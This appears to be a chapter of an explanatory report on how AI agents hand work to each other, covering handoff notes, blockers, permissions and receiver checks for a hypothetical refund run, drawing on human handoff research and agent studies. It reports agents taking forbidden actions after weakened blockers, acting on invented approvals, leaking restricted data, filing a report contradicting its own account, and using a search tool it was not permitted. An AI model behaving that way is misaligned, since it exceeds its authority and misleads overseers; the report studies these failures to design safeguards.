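People who hand over badly often don't notice. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago after they had handed over 72 patients. For each patient, the outgoing doctor predicted what the incoming doctor would name as the most important information, and the incoming doctor then named it. In 60% of cases, the outgoing doctor had failed to convey the most important item but believed they had conveyed it. The two also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Both nevertheless rated the handoffs highly.

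The conditions were better than in many hospitals. UChicago Medicine reports that the doctors met in a designated room with senior colleagues supervising, and could consult the written notes during the interviews. But the study covered a single hospital, and a receiver who named a different item may still have heard the one the sender had in mind. The 60% therefore measures disagreement about what mattered, and the share of information lost completely may be lower.

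Chang and colleagues found that tasks were communicated effectively 65% of the time and advice about what might happen 69% of the time, but plain facts only 38% of the time. A receiver who is told only "Her potassium is low" has to work out why it matters, while "If her potassium is still low at midnight, give her another dose" makes that clear.

Chang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentric thinking. Speakers know what they mean, so they find it hard to imagine how their words sound to someone who doesn't. Knowing the listener can make this worse. In experiments in *The Closeness-Communication Bias*, people tried to convey a particular meaning with ambiguous phrases and overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The researchers suggest that people pay closer attention to a stranger's perspective because they know they have to.

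### Read-back and control rooms

A read-back should expose this kind of overconfidence. Read-backs became much more common in the nine hospitals, but they were only one part of the programme, so the study can't show what they achieved on their own. Even a perfect read-back won't tell the receiver what the sender left out, unless hearing the summary reminds the sender of it.

Patterson and colleagues looked for 21 handoff strategies in notes from 422 hours of observation at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of them in at least one place. The two they never found in the shift changes they studied were read-back, which has a reputation as standard practice in high-risk industries, and going through the information in the same order every time. Both resemble parts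 of I-PASS.

Staff in these control rooms relied on other safeguards:

- **They looked for themselves.** Before taking over, nuclear operators reviewed the control panels and alarms, and in three of the four settings the incoming person read the recent log entries first.
- **They asked questions.** At mission control, 8 of 75 questions were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?"
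- **They made the moment of transfer visible.** An ambulance dispatcher took over by sitting down at the desk and plugging in the headphones. Doing so too early was "almost insulting".
- **They waited if necessary.** Staff usually finished short critical tasks before handing over. At mission control, a shift once delayed the transfer for several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.
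- **They overlapped.** Outgoing flight controllers stayed for an hour and could correct their successors' misunderstandings.

Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of these strategies prevents accidents. They also used notes that observers had taken for other purposes, so they may have missed some read-backs. Their comparison with hospitals is still useful. A dispatcher doesn't need to say where each ambulance is because a map shows it. Clinicians have no such overview of their patients, so they have to say more during a handoff, which creates more chances for error.

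### What carries over to software agents

None of these studies involved software agents, so any lesson for them is an inference. It depends on whether the cause of a problem among people also exists among agents:

| Finding among people | Likely cause | Does it plausibly apply to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers miss what the sender left out | They know only what they hear or look up | Yes, agents are in the same position |
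| Senders overestimate how clear they were | They know the context and the receiver doesn't | Probably, because an agent also writes its note with the whole task in view |
| Tasks and if-then advice come across better than facts | Partly memory, partly that facts need interpreting | Partly, since an agent can reread the note but may still misjudge what a fact means |
| Tired staff omit more | Fatigue | No, although an agent can lose the early part of a long conversation |
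| Staff gradually abandon the format | Habit and workload | No, because a program can reject a note with a missing field |
| Some senior doctors don't accept dissent | Hierarchy | Not for this reason, although an agent may also follow a faulty instruction without objecting |

The first inference is the safest because it doesn't depend on psychology. The second is less certain. Agents built on the same model share their training, as old friends share a history, but each has read different things during the task. An agent that treats its partner as a copy of itself might leave out the information its partner lacks. Only experiments with agents can show how often this happens.

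The finding about facts and if-then advice suggests a simple precaution for the refund run. B's contract requires it to report that finance has not approved payment, but C must work out what to do about that. B could also write "Do not pay until finance has approved this file."

Agents can often look up the current state directly, as C does with recent refunds, and in this respect they resemble control-room staff more than hospital staff. Inspecting the system first may therefore suit them better than a longer note does. The visible transfer also has a close equivalent if the program that holds the payment credentials releases them only to the agent in charge.

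There are two reasons not to copy hospital practice too closely. First, hospitals can't avoid shift changes because people have to sleep, whereas an orchestrator can often leave a task with the agent that has the most context. Second, hospitals got their best results from a whole programme of workshops, observation and feedback, whereas a template for agents would copy only the five headings. The orthopaedic surgeons, who relied mainly on a template and reminder emails, got better notes but no measurable change in their patients' outcomes.

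## What the sender should pass on

Researchers can interrupt an agent's task, give identical copies of it to many receivers, and change only the information that comes with it, which no hospital could allow. Four studies from 2026 used versions of this method. Their results look contradictory at first because a longer history helped some receivers and hindered others.

### A blocker that no longer blocks

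A sender can mention a problem without making clear that it must be resolved before the work continues. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to share a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and a reviewing agent correctly points out that the approval is missing. The agent that writes the handoff note calls the approval "a formality" that should not block the deadline. The receiver acknowledges that the approval is missing but tries to send the summary anyway.

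Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields. For the missing approval in the refund run, they would be:

| Field | What it tells the receiver | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Which action is forbidden for now | C must not pay |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval of the refunds |
| Owner | Who can resolve it | The finance department |
| Fallback | What the receiver may do instead | Ask for approval and wait |

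The experiment used fictional company tasks, such as exporting customer data without permission. One agent with full information reviewed the task, a second model call wrote the handoff note, and a third chose an action from a fixed list. The third call received the note and the goal but not the company's policy. In all 1,296 runs of the main comparison, the reviewer recognised the blocker, so any loss of that information happened after the review.

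Sun and colleagues then varied how the note treated the blocker. They counted it as deactivated if the note omitted it, postponed it, reduced it to a caveat or left out details needed to act on it. These were the main results:

| Treatment of the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, but with its fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
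| Placed behind a deadline | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Set against an apparent consensus | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Compared with an earlier exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Worked into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened several times in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The most dangerous treatment was leaving the approval for the next agent to settle, which replaces a named person's duty with a check that the receiver might skip. Repeated shortening damaged more notes but led to about half as many forbidden actions, so damage to a note does not reliably predict what the receiver will do.

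These rates don't measure how often ordinary notes lose a blocker, because the researchers chose conditions likely to weaken it. They also told the receiver to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so a receiver that went ahead despite a softened blocker was following its instructions. Results also varied widely between models. Averaged over all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini deactivated 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action, while the worst configuration chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs.

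Next, Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and repaired them in different ways. They ran each version twice, through two different setups for the receiver:

| Repair | Receiver recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
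| All except the owner | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

A separate comparison used newly written notes and added one field at a time. Without any repair, receivers chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding the prerequisite barely reduced the rate, to 73.4%, while adding the owner reduced it to 21.9%, the fallback to 10.9% and the stop status to zero. A receiver may still go ahead after reading "approval is missing", but "do not send" leaves much less room for interpretation.

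The zeros partly reflect the design, because the repairs also updated the note's status fields and sometimes its recommended action, and the receiver was told to respect an explicit blocker. The results show that a clear blocker works on a receiver instructed to obey it. The other three fields are still worth including, because a receiver told only not to pay can't tell whom to ask or when it may continue.

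### How a safe action can hide a damaged note

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 notes as they were and told the receiver to check for authorization before acting. This reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter version of the instruction reduced it to zero. But 95.3% of the notes still had a deactivated blocker, so someone who checked only the final action would have wrongly concluded that the handoffs worked.

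The difference matters when another agent uses the same note. In the refund run, a program withholds the payment credentials until finance approves the file, so C can't pay even if B's note calls the approval a formality. But if the orchestrator also gives B's note to an agent that writes to customers, the payment check won't stop that agent from telling 1,240 people that their money is on its way. So the shop needs the check to protect the payment and an accurate note to protect everything else that depends on the approval.

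### Lost restrictions and invented permissions

Restrictions on the use of information are also easily lost. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested handoff notes in 36 office scenarios that contained private details and restrictions on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well the restrictions survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully preserved. Free-text notes without a length limit scored about 0.80. With a limit of 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, while nearly all the facts survived. When a note keeps a private detail but loses the restriction, the next agent can't tell from the note that the detail is private.

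The wording of a restriction also affected whether the receiver followed it. With vague wording such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the private detail in 73% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 50%. With an explicit restriction, all three models tested revealed it in under 15% of cases. The best method was a separate field listing who may see each piece of information, which reduced leaks to 0 of 48 for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B. When Wang and colleagues put the wrong people in that field, leaks rose to 44 of 48. They took the correct entries from the known right answers, but in practice someone has to supply them.

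Agents also make the opposite mistake and add permissions or restrictions that nobody issued. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studies agents that summarise their work when they run out of room and then continue from the summary. In one case, someone approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary still described the change as approved, subject to a condition, and the agent that continued from it made the change in two of four runs.

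Such errors were uncommon. On tasks Chu had not used for development, two small open-weight models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries and an approval in 0.1% and 1.3%. These are minimum figures, because Chu examined only the summaries a program had flagged. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, although Chu had not planned this analysis. The invented restrictions seemed less harmful, because removing them had no significant effect in the planned test on how often the next agent asked for confirmation.

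Chu also tried adding the correct permissions to a summary that contained a planted false approval, but they only partly overrode it. The sender should therefore not describe an approval in its own words. It can instead point to the record where finance enters its decisions, so that the receiver can look up the current status. In the agents' general instructions, Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that explained where such requirements come from, which cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries.

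### Taking over unfinished work

Blockers and permissions take only a few lines. Deciding how much of the sender's history to pass on is harder, especially when the work is unfinished. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this on 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software faults and tests check the result. They interrupted an agent after its first change to the code, after its first test result and, if a test failed, after its next change. This produced 181 interruption points.

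A successor then continued from the same files with the original task description. In addition, it received one of the following:

- **Nothing else.** The successor had to infer everything from the files.
- **The full log.** This contained every command, result and message so far.
- **A free summary.** The first agent's model wrote it from the log.
- **A structured note.** A program filled in the facts, such as which files had changed and what the last test command and its result were. The model added its understanding of the problem, its remaining doubts and a recommended next step.

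Three open-weight models served as successors, for 2,172 runs in total. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, which are the successor's actions and the responses from its tools:

| Passed on with the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
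| Free summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Every kind of history saved effort, cutting events by 20% to 59% and the text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less reliable. The full log raised the solve rate significantly for all three models, but the two kinds of note did so only for Devstral.

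The successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the log, compared with about 10,000 with a note. The log still reduced the total amount of text, because the successor spent fewer steps rediscovering what its predecessor had already found. For a task that runs for days, the log may be too long to pass on.

History was especially useful after a failed test, because the files show the current code but not what went wrong with it. At these points, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with either the log or the free summary. History also helped at the 61 of 181 points where the code already solved the task and the successor only had to keep it working. Devstral did so in 77.0% of these cases with the files alone and in 98.4% with the free summary.

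Neither the structured note nor the free summary was better overall. In one task, only the structured note led to a solution, because it named the fault, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its own fix. In another, the structured note left the test status unclear and the successor failed, though it succeeded when given the log or the free summary instead. When KC and Budathoki read the runs, they also found notes that gave a correct account but omitted an exact command, and successors that trusted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation.

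These were programming tasks for fairly small models, and the main comparison ran each combination only once. The savings in effort are still well supported, because they also appeared in repeated runs and with other models as the predecessor. The figures don't include the effort of writing the notes.

### Summaries of summaries

In a longer chain, each agent may write its note from the previous agent's note, and this repeated rewriting can cause most of the loss. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right. Players score up to five marks per attempt, and every attempt starts from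 a different situation, so only knowledge of the rules carries over.

Liu compared one agent that played eight attempts and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one attempt each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. That was enough space for the rules, because the designers' own notes fitted within the limit, and all six models scored at least 4.61 out of 5 with those notes.

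All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after four attempts. For the other two, it did only as well as the single agent did after two and a half or three attempts.

To find out where the loss arose, Liu added two more arrangements. In one, the agents still played from a 300-character note, but whoever wrote the note could read the full record of all earlier attempts. In the other, each agent received the full record and no note. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in the later attempts, on the ten games where its loss was largest:

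| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent plays all eight attempts | 4.24 |
| Each new agent receives the full record | 4.29 |
| Each new agent receives a note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| Each new agent receives a note written from the last note and one attempt | 1.65 |

The total loss, 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks, divides into three parts:

```
change of agent         4.24 − 4.29  =  −0.05
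shortening once         4.29 − 3.47  =   0.82
shortening repeatedly   3.47 − 1.65  =   1.82
```

Changing the agent did not lower the marks. Writing each note from the full record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 marks lost, or 70%. For GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, it recovered 82%. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, it recovered only 40%, apparently because Terra was worse at summarising a long record. Liu selected these games for their large losses, which may exaggerate the benefit, but the result for GPT-6.1 Sol on all 56 games was similar, at about 61%.

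Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has understood. If a rule becomes clear only after several attempts, the early clues look unimportant, so the writer leaves them out and a later agent can't combine them with its own. This fits the results for games that GPT-6.1 Sol could work out within two attempts, where the chain lost almost nothing. A correct fact in one note stayed in the next almost 90% of the time, but a missing fact appeared there only about 15% of the time.

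Better instructions for the writer made little difference. Liu asked the writer to revise the previous note, keep a ledger of confirmed and open points, and mark everything it had verified. None of these helped nearly as much as reading the record. Longer notes did help, probably because they had room for observations as well as conclusions. GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain scored 3.83 with 1,500 characters per note and 1.65 with 300.

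The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't expect the loss to be the same size in real work. But something similar could easily happen in the refund run. A might notice that a few orders have an old tax rate, and B that a few prices look odd. Neither observation seems worth putting in a note, but together they could reveal a second billing fault. The orchestrator should therefore keep the agents' full logs and write any later summary from them, instead of summarising C's summary of B's summary.

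### When the sender's history gets in the way

The studies by Liu and by KC and Budathoki suggest that a receiver benefits from as much history as it can handle. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) found an important exception in a study of programming agents that switch mid-task between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the receiver always started with the files as the sender had left them, but it got the full history, a summary or no history.

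The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered. At 0%, the pair solved only as many tasks as the weaker model alone, and at 100% as many as the stronger model alone:

| What the receiver got | Weaker to stronger, Claude | Weaker to stronger, GPT | Stronger to weaker, Claude | Stronger to weaker, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
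| Summary by the sender | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the receiver | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No history | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

When a weaker model handed off to a stronger one, the stronger model did best without the history. In the other direction, the weaker model did worst without it. The difference between the full history and none was statistically significant for both pairs of models in both directions. A plausible reason is that a weak model's mistakes distract a strong one, while a strong model's reasoning guides a weak one. With no history, the weaker models took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the switch as they did with the sender's summary.

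For the Claude pair, even the weaker model's half-finished code seems to have hurt the results. Continuing with the full history solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 per task. Discarding both the history and the code and starting again with Opus would have solved 79.2% at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the abandoned work. A fresh start is only possible while nothing irreversible has happened. The shop can have a stronger agent rebuild A's list from the beginning, but it can't restart the payments that way.

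This also helps explain why KC and Budathoki found the full log so useful. The successor agents in their study were not much stronger than the agent they replaced. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks from the files alone, gained the most from the log, as we would expect from the results of Ganz and colleagues.

Ganz and colleagues found that the type of task matters too. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time, a stronger Claude model that took over with the full history recovered 86% of the gap. In long web searches, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8%. In both cases, the history contains information the receiver needs, such as the user's requirements or earlier search results. The researchers did not test these tasks with less history, so a shorter version might have worked better. They also switched models at fixed points, whereas a real user would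 usually switch when the weaker model gets stuck.

### Field names lost in paraphrase

A summary can get the meaning right and still be useless if the receiver needs the exact words. Srivastava and colleagues found an example when they traced the missing field names in *AppSci-Bench*. In a build by Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator had to get a programming agent to build an agent that reviews contracts. The orchestrator had the name of the field that would contain each contract, "file_data", but it told the programming agent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The programming agent guessed three other names, "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished reviewer never read the contracts.

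The orchestrator lost this field name in 29 builds, 24 of which were among the 42 builds for contract review. In contract review, the affected agents scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between the models, because weaker ones lost the name more often and would have built worse agents anyway.

The orchestrator had instructions to include relevant context, but not to copy the interface word for word. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the programming agent the interface specification as a file. This is better than a stricter instruction because the orchestrator would no longer have to decide which details matter.

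### What to copy, summarise, link or leave out

These results suggest treating four kinds of information differently:

| Treatment | What it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy exactly | Blockers, restrictions, field names, units, commands and their results | A small change of wording can change what the receiver does |
| Summarise from the full record | What the sender did, why it made unusual choices, what it doubts | The receiver needs the meaning but not every step |
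| Link | The full log, and anything that may change, such as approvals and balances | A copy would be too long or go out of date |
| Leave out | Abandoned reasoning, and private data the receiver doesn't need | It can mislead the receiver or leak |

A program should do the copying wherever it can, because an agent that retypes a blocker may make it sound less serious. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, a program copied facts such as the last test result.

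Failed attempts are the hardest case. A successor benefits from knowing that a test failed, but a weaker predecessor's explanation of the failure can mislead a strong successor. The best compromise is probably to copy the command and its result, give the explanation in one sentence marked as a guess, and link to the full log. None of these studies tested a short note with an optional log, so this is an inference from their separate findings.

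How much reasoning to pass on depends on which agent is stronger. If the orchestrator moves a task to a stronger model because a weaker one got stuck, it should pass on the contract, any blockers and the observed facts, but little of the earlier reasoning. A weaker receiver should also get the stronger agent's reasoning, in full or in a good summary. Every note should include blockers and restrictions.

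### The handoff note for the refund run

Suppose that B has finished and C is next. The orchestrator's program fills in the first part of the note, and B writes the second:

```
HANDOFF NOTE, AGENT B TO AGENT C, REFUND RUN, 10:25

PART 1: FILLED IN BY THE PROGRAM

When a refund payment still needs approval, the sender should tell the receiving agent not to pay until the finance department has approved the exact version of refunds.csv being handed over. The sender should make clear that no agent can give this approval. In the meantime, the receiving agent should ask finance to review the file, report "waiting for approval" to the orchestrator, and stop. The sender should also tell it to look up the approval status in approvals/refund-run, and that nothing in the handoff note counts as approval.

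File            refund-run/B/refunds.csv, version 1
Columns         customer_number, amount_cents (whole cents), currency (EUR)
Contents        1,240 refunds, 4,830,000 cents in total (48,300.00 euros)
Exceptions      None
Task            Contract for agent C, version 1
Full log        refund-run/B/log

PART 2: WRITTEN BY AGENT B

Status          Complete: B has dealt with every customer on A's list.
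Unusual cases   31 customers had two faulty orders. Each has one row,
                with both refunds added together.
May change      Refunds made by hand are included up to 10:00. If an
                employee has refunded a customer since then, do not pay
                that row. Report it to the orchestrator.
Not checked     Whether the billing system found every faulty order.
```

The blocker comes first and contains all four fields. Without that part, B might have written only "Refunds complete, finance approval still to come". That sentence is accurate, but it gives only the prerequisite, which did very little on its own in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The line about who decides also prevents C from treating the approval as its own decision.

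The blocker stays accurate after finance makes its decision because it includes the condition that must be met before C pays and where C can check it. "Finance has not approved the refunds" would become false as soon as finance approved them, and C would then have a note that contradicts the record.

B's part is short because C doesn't need the details of how B applied the pricing rules. C does need a note about the 31 combined refunds, since it might otherwise treat the larger amounts as errors. The advice about recent refunds is in if-then form, which doctors in the hospital studies understood better than plain facts. "Complete" describes only B's own task, and a program still has to check whether it is true.

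The note leaves out the calculations B tried and abandoned. They remain in the log, where a person can find them if a customer disputes a refund. The note also leaves out customer names, because B has no access to them and C can get the payment details from the payment system.

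## What the receiver should check before starting

C's note is clear, but it could still be wrong or out of date, or come from an agent with no right to order payments, so C has several things to check before it pays anyone. It makes sense to check the inputs first and the budget last, because there is no point in budgeting for a task that C can't or mustn't do.

### What agents check on their own

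*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, published in October 2026, studies agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. Each agent had private files and tools and could reach the others only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, ranging from legal work to contract negotiation, with models that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. They sorted the problems into 20 failure modes, called A²-Failures.

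Agents in these runs sometimes redid a calculation, but none fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. In one scenario, a team had to find the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one member had web access. After its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, that agent concluded that it had no access, without trying the command line. When this happened, the other agents accepted its report and the team gave up.

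The finding is a little less striking than it sounds because an agent often could not have opened its partner's private files, though it could have asked for the file or a second source. The researchers also used AI agents to label most of the traces, so they may have missed some checks. They make no claim about how often each failure occurs.

Agents verified each other's work when the procedure required it. In one handoff of a trained model, the receiving agent had to run a numerical comparison. The first version failed, and the receiver approved the model only after later rounds showed no difference. The receiver's checks should therefore be a fixed procedure, run by a program where possible, because an agent is unlikely to think of them on its own.

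The procedure must also specify what happens when a check fails. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent noticed that its team leader had isolated the wrong server. The analyst objected, but the leader refused to change the target. The analyst then entered the wrong server in its own report form, although its written account named the right one.

### Are the inputs present and current?

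An agent that lacks a document may declare it unavailable without asking its teammates for it. In one legal task, the lead agent wrote that nobody had supplied the text of a zoning ordinance, and it took every standard it cited from another document. The only other agent on the team had the ordinance, but the lead never contacted that agent. The work still scored 0.91 out of 1.

Whether agents contacted each other depended mainly on the wording of the task. They usually contacted a colleague if the assignment named the documents that colleague held, but often did not if they had only a directory of colleagues. This is another reason for the contract to state where each input comes from.

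An answer that hasn't arrived yet is also a missing input. Lead agents often submitted their work while a colleague was still preparing a reply, and did so more often in larger teams. In one run, a specialist that held a crucial expert report was waiting for a third agent before answering. By the time it sent its assessment, the lead had finished and the message could not be delivered. A receiver should keep a list of its open questions, each with a deadline and a rule for what to do if no answer comes. If C asks B about an unusually large refund, C can't pay that customer until B replies.

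A program can check that a file is current by comparing its hash, or fingerprint, with the one in the contract. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even a single digit. The receiver needs to look up again any information that changes outside the file, such as refunds made by hand.

### Is the sender entitled to ask?

The receiver should check both who sent a message and whether that sender is allowed to make the request. Even if B proves its identity, it has no authority to order a payment. The documentation for A2A's Go library on pkg.go.dev lists separate errors for a caller that hasn't proved its identity and a caller that lacks permission.

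This matters most when the receiver can do more than the sender. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the "confused deputy", an agent tricked into misusing its valid credentials. B can't move money, but it could ask C to, and C's permissions would allow the payment, so C must check the authority behind the request. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent delegating part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires, so that authority can shrink but not grow along a chain.

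A familiar model name can distort the receiving agent's judgment. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one of an orchestrator's four subagents a risky goal and varied the identities that the orchestrator saw. Swapping labels between the orchestrator's own model family and other families nearly tripled how often it obtained the risky subagent's response. The orchestrator still acted on that response in 72% of cases where another subagent contradicted it. Hiding the identities was the most consistent of the three defences tested. A program should therefore check the sender's verified account against a list of permissions, and the agent that judges the content doesn't need to know which model wrote it.

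### Do the instructions conflict?

An instruction can change each time an agent passes it on. A²-Failures calls this scope distortion. Agents dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements, and the next agent then did something that nobody had authorised. In a related case, a coordinator asked a legal agent about a discount, which it approved on conditions that included a 7% cap on price increases at renewal. The coordinator never forwarded the conditions to the agent that maintained the customer record, so the record lacked them.

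A receiver can detect such changes only if it sees the original limits. C should get its contract directly from the orchestrator and compare any later instruction with it. If the two conflict, C should follow the stricter one until the orchestrator decides. This rule is safer for payments, but it doesn't resolve every conflict. If one instruction sets a deadline of today and another requires an approval that will take until tomorrow, C can't satisfy both and has to report the problem.

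Agents may be reluctant to object because their training rewards agreement and following instructions. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to aviation and medicine, where a large gap in rank can keep a junior colleague from questioning an order. They suggest that agents should question requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context. A contract can make this easier by listing the conflicts that C must report, so that C doesn't have to decide whether an objection is welcome.

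### Which statements are evidence?

A claim is something the sender asserts, while evidence is something the receiver can check without trusting the sender. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), Bishop, Stull and colleagues point out that an ordinary summary hides this difference, because the reader can't tell which statements the system's records support and which rest only on someone's memory. They built software that compares a worker's report with the records, marks the source of each fact and preserves any contradictions. Its reports contained much less misinformation than a language model's direct summaries of the same material, and the researchers estimated that the two were about equally useful. However, they tested only 13 situations and did not observe anyone continuing the work.

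*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the idea to messages between agents. In an example close to the refund run, one agent asks another to refund 120 dollars and says that a named person approved the refund, that the tests passed and that it has looked up the order. A signature on the message would prove only who made these claims.

In Ghosh's system, a separate service records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't write to. The sender attaches the relevant records, and the receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim fails if it is malformed or the records contradict it. A claim backed only by the agent's own report can't count as proven, even if it is true.

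Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 contained a lie. Plain A2A, which has no means of checking such claims, accepted all 712. The new system rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Ghosh designed both the system and the lies, so other attackers might get more lies past it. The system also depends on the recording service being honest.

All 10 lies that got through used evidence that was genuine but out of date. For example, a sender could cite a test that passed before the code changed but now fails. The same could happen to C if finance approved the refunds at 11:00 and withdrew its approval at 11:20. Proof of the first decision would still be genuine, so C also has to look up the current status.

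A record's reliability also depends on who can write to it. The entry in `approvals/refund-run` is evidence because only the finance department can change it. If B could write there too, the entry would be no stronger evidence than B's own claim.

### Can the receiver finish within the budget?

Suppose agent C has to pay 1,240 customers and its contract allows 50,000 tokens. If C makes a separate tool call for each payment, at 200 tokens per call, it needs 248,000 tokens and will run out after 250 customers, leaving the rest unpaid. A single batch payment might take a few thousand tokens. A rough estimate like this is enough for C to choose the batch, but C has to make it before the first payment because it can't take the money back.

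The receiver should also try its tools on something harmless, such as looking up an old payment. This would reveal an expired password. It would also keep the receiver from assuming that a working tool is unavailable, as the agent with web access did. But the receiver should try only the tools that its contract permits, and then report what it cannot do. In another run of the World Cup task, where no agent was supposed to have web access, one got the answer through a search function on its model provider's server.

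### Proceed, ask, read back or refuse

After these checks, the receiver has four options:

| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The checks pass, or the open point is minor and easy to correct | Any error the checks missed travels further |
| Ask | Someone can supply the missing answer | Delay, and often a person's attention |
| Read back | Nothing seems to be missing, but a misunderstanding would be expensive | One more message in each direction |
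| Refuse | A precondition fails, the sender lacks authority, or nobody can answer in time | The work stops, perhaps because of a false alarm |

Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

```
chance that the guess is wrong × loss if it is wrong  >  cost of asking
```

Suppose 60 of the affected customers have already received a 10-euro voucher as an apology, and the pricing rules don't specify whether to subtract it from the refund. A wrong guess would make the total refund wrong by 600 euros. If B has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss is 180 euros, while ten minutes of an accountant's time costs perhaps 10 euros, so B should ask. If the open question is the order of the rows in a file, B can choose one and mention it in its report.

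The formula requires an accurate estimate of the chance of error, but language models are often overconfident. For irreversible actions, it is therefore safer to decide in advance which questions the agent must ask. Asking too many questions is also harmful. Tomašev and colleagues note that people who are constantly asked for confirmation start to approve requests without looking at them.

Agents seem to ask too little, as the missed requirements in *AppSci-Bench* suggested. In the legal tasks of the A²-Failures study, many lead agents worked around missing documents. In 46 runs, a lead using OpenAI's Codex software neither contacted the other agents nor mentioned them. Runs in which the lead contacted every specialist scored higher on average, but the advantage shrank among runs with the same lead software, so better leads probably explain part of it.

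Read-back between agents seems to be untested. The closest example in the A²-Failures traces is a negotiation over cloud services. Before filing the contract, the buyer's agent listed the terms it was about to record, including the dates, the monthly amount and the discount, and asked the seller's agent to report any difference. The seller's agent confirmed them, the buyer's agent redid the arithmetic, and the two records matched. But this is a single successful run, and without a comparison we can't tell whether the records would have matched without the read-back.

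*Concordat* (2026) describes a related technique for conversations with customers. In its simulated airline, policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes. A program blocks the tools that change a booking until the customer's message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and blocks them again after any other reply. This prevents the agent from skipping the question, but because the program only matches words, a reply such as "Yes, but not on Friday" would also unlock the tools.

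The receiver should state what it is about to do, because an agent can repeat a note perfectly and still misread it. A program can then compare the numbers in that plan with the expected ones, instead of checking that the receiver said it understood. If C misread 4,830,000 cents as euros, it would plan to pay 4,830,000 euros, and a program that expects 48,300 would stop it. As with people, a read-back won't reveal anything the sender left out. It may also miss a mistake if both agents run on the same model and misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way.

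### How A2A handles questions and refusals

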